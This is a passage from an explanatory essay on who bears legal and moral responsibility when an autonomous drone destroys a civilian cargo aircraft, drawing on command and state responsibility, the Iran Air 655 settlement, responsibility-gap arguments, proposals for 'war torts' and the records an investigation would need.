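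Human Rights Watch argues that command responsibility could never apply to an autonomous weapon, because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate and a machine lacks the state of mind needed to commit one. That is right, but it matters less than it seems because the drone is the commander's weapon, not a subordinate, so a prosecutor would charge the commander directly for ordering the launch. Command responsibility would become relevant if the commander had deliberately sent drones to attack civilian aircraft and a general had ignored reports of it.

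The operator launched the drone as ordered and then lost contact with it. If the last video before the link failed showed an airline's name on the fuselage, and there was still time to abort, the operator might have had the knowledge that Article 30 requires. But a prosecutor would need to prove that the operator noticed the name, and someone who has just seen the label "Il-76" may not look for an airline's name.

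### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. This rule is part of the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) explains that under these articles, responsibility arises from the breach of an international obligation. The claimant doesn't have to prove what any individual was thinking, unless the broken rule itself requires it.

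The breach could have happened long before the launch. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) covers acts and omissions in a weapon's development as well as its use. In the airport case, planners may have ignored the reports about the apron, or the state may have fielded the drone without a proper legal review.

But if no such reports had existed and the planners had done everything feasible, the state would have broken no rule and would owe nothing for the deaths. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, calls this a built-in accountability gap in the law of armed conflict, because nobody is liable for harm that was lawful and unintended.

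Even a clear breach may not bring the families any money. They can't sue a state at the International Court of Justice, so their own government has to take up the case. The court can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Foreign courts usually have to grant a state immunity for what its armed forces do in war. A US federal statute keeps the government immune from claims arising from combat. In the Koohi case, the judges added that they would have reached the same result if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

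### How the United States settled over Iran Air 655

The crew of the Vincennes had mistaken Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter. The United States offered the victims' families *ex gratia* payments, which are made as a favour rather than because the law requires them. A government legal opinion, *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, records that the president made the offer "for humanitarian reasons". One of the Koohi judges wrote that the United States had made a point of not acknowledging any wrongdoing.

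Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in February 1996. Under the court's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million. The heirs of 248 Iranian victims were allotted $61.8 million, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The other $70 million settled separate cases at the Iran-US Claims Tribunal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. The agreement included no separate sum for the airliner, although Iran gave up all its claims over the incident.

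In the agreement, the United States expressed "deep regret" but did not admit liability. The text also states that it isn't a legal precedent. The agreement is still a useful guide to how states might settle over the cargo aircraft, because it let the United States compensate the families without conceding that its crew had broken the law.

The settlement depended on conditions that might not exist after a drone strike. Everyone knew which ship had fired, Iran could bring a case under aviation treaties, and it had other disputes with the United States to settle at the same time. Even so, the agreement took more than seven years. If the drone at the airport had no markings, the victims' government would first have to prove who sent it.

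### Is there a responsibility gap?

We normally hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this seems unfair when the machine can learn, because nobody can fully predict what it will do. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

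The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that neither the programmer nor the commander could fairly be blamed for an autonomous weapon's choices, and that punishing a machine made no sense. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so it would be wrong to use such weapons. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds in 2015 and called for a ban.

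The strike at the airport doesn't fit Matthias's argument well. The detector found an Il-76, just as its developers expected it to. Nobody had predicted that the Il-76 would belong to an airline, but that oversight had nothing to do with machine learning. A hand-written program that recognised Il-76s perfectly could have destroyed the same aircraft.

His argument fits better if snow makes the detector mistake an airliner for an Il-76. Even then, the users can know roughly how often the detector fails, even if they can't predict each failure. Gunners who fire inaccurate artillery at a town are responsible for doing so, although they don't know where each shell will land.

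For this reason, some critics say that people who launch a weapon they can't predict are already responsible for what it does. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that using autonomous systems doesn't necessarily create a responsibility gap. This reply works well for moral blame and military discipline if the commander knew the risks or could have found out about them, but less well if the developer hid them. Human Rights Watch's narrower point about criminal law still holds, because carelessness doesn't amount to the intent that a war crimes court requires.

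Sometimes there may be no one to blame. If civilian aircraft had never used the military apron before, the commander and everyone else might have acted reasonably even though two people died. Someone would still have to decide who should bear the loss.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes that the state should answer for a wrongful strike. In a 2016 article, she argues that criminal law is the wrong tool for unintended harm because it exists to punish blameworthy acts. Tort law makes people pay for harm they cause to others, and Crootof writes that it "was specifically designed to solve this exact problem". It grew with the accidents of the Industrial Revolution, and she expects autonomous weapons to lead to international "war torts". If states were liable without proof of fault, the ground crew's families would only have to show that the state's drone caused the deaths.

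Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it doesn't punish those responsible or deter future harm. It is right about punishment, although Crootof wants war torts to complement criminal law rather than replace it. Its point about deterrence is weaker. If the cargo aircraft was worth $10 million and the state paid each family the Iran Air average, a 1-in-80 risk would give each launch an expected compensation cost of about $131,000. An air force that had to pay this from its own budget would have a reason to spend up to that much on removing the risk, for example by watching the apron for longer.

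A rule that covered only autonomous weapons would be easy to evade, because the state could claim that a pilot had locked the drone on to the aircraft, and nobody could disprove this from the wreckage. Liability for all unintended harm to civilians would close that loophole, but it would cost states far more, so they would be less likely to accept it.

### What an investigation would need

Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had a surviving ship and crew. Data recorded by the ship's Aegis system showed that the airliner was climbing when crew members thought it was descending. The drone at the airport had no link for sending images home, so when it destroyed itself, it probably destroyed the only copy of its last images.

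The software might survive elsewhere, but the air force may have retrained it since the launch. The new version could classify the same picture differently, so testing it would reveal little about the strike.

The state that launched the drone holds the remaining records, most of which are secret. Hencely relied largely on the Army's investigation, according to Bracewell (2026), an American law firm. The Army had found Fluor primarily responsible, which gave it little reason to hide the report. A military that expected an investigation to blame its own commander might never release the findings. The three dissenting justices worried that suits like Hencely's could force the disclosure of sensitive combat documents.

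An international court might partly make up for missing records by allowing more use of circumstantial evidence. The International Court of Justice allowed this in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania alone controlled the area. A court could reason similarly about a state that holds all the records of a drone strike, though this would extend the 1949 ruling.

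An introduction to an article by Abou-Elias and Mauldin, of the campaign group Women for Weapons Trade Transparency, lists the sensor, the code, the algorithm, human orders and emergent behaviour as possible sources of error. To tell these apart, and to find out who knew about the danger, investigators would need several kinds of record:

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
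| Exact software version, target list and threshold | Whether the drone would attack the same aircraft again | Launching state, developer |
| Mode, area and time limit at launch | Whether a person chose the aircraft, and whether the drone obeyed its limits | Launching state |
| Images and scores from the flight | What the detector reported, and whether airline markings were visible | Launching state, if they survive |
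| Log of the radio link | When contact ended, and whether anyone could still have stopped the attack | Launching state |
| Satellite pictures and intelligence from before launch | What the commander knew about the apron | Launching state |
| Test reports and the legal review | Which dangers the state had examined | Launching state, tester |
| Contract and written warnings | Whether the contractor defence applies | Launching state, developer |
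| Wreckage, parking records and cargo papers | Who sent the drone, who owned the aircraft and what it was carrying | The state that was attacked |

A recorder that survives the explosion could preserve the images, but the enemy might recover it and learn how to deceive the detector. Encrypting the data would reduce that danger. Verifying the software is easier. Before each launch, the air force could give an outside body a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software that changes if anyone alters the program. Investigators could later use it to check that they had the right version, and the outside body would never see the software.

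The air force would have to keep these records for every launch, because it wouldn't know which strikes had gone wrong. With the drone out of contact, it might first hear about the cargo aircraft from enemy news reports, after it had retrained the detector.
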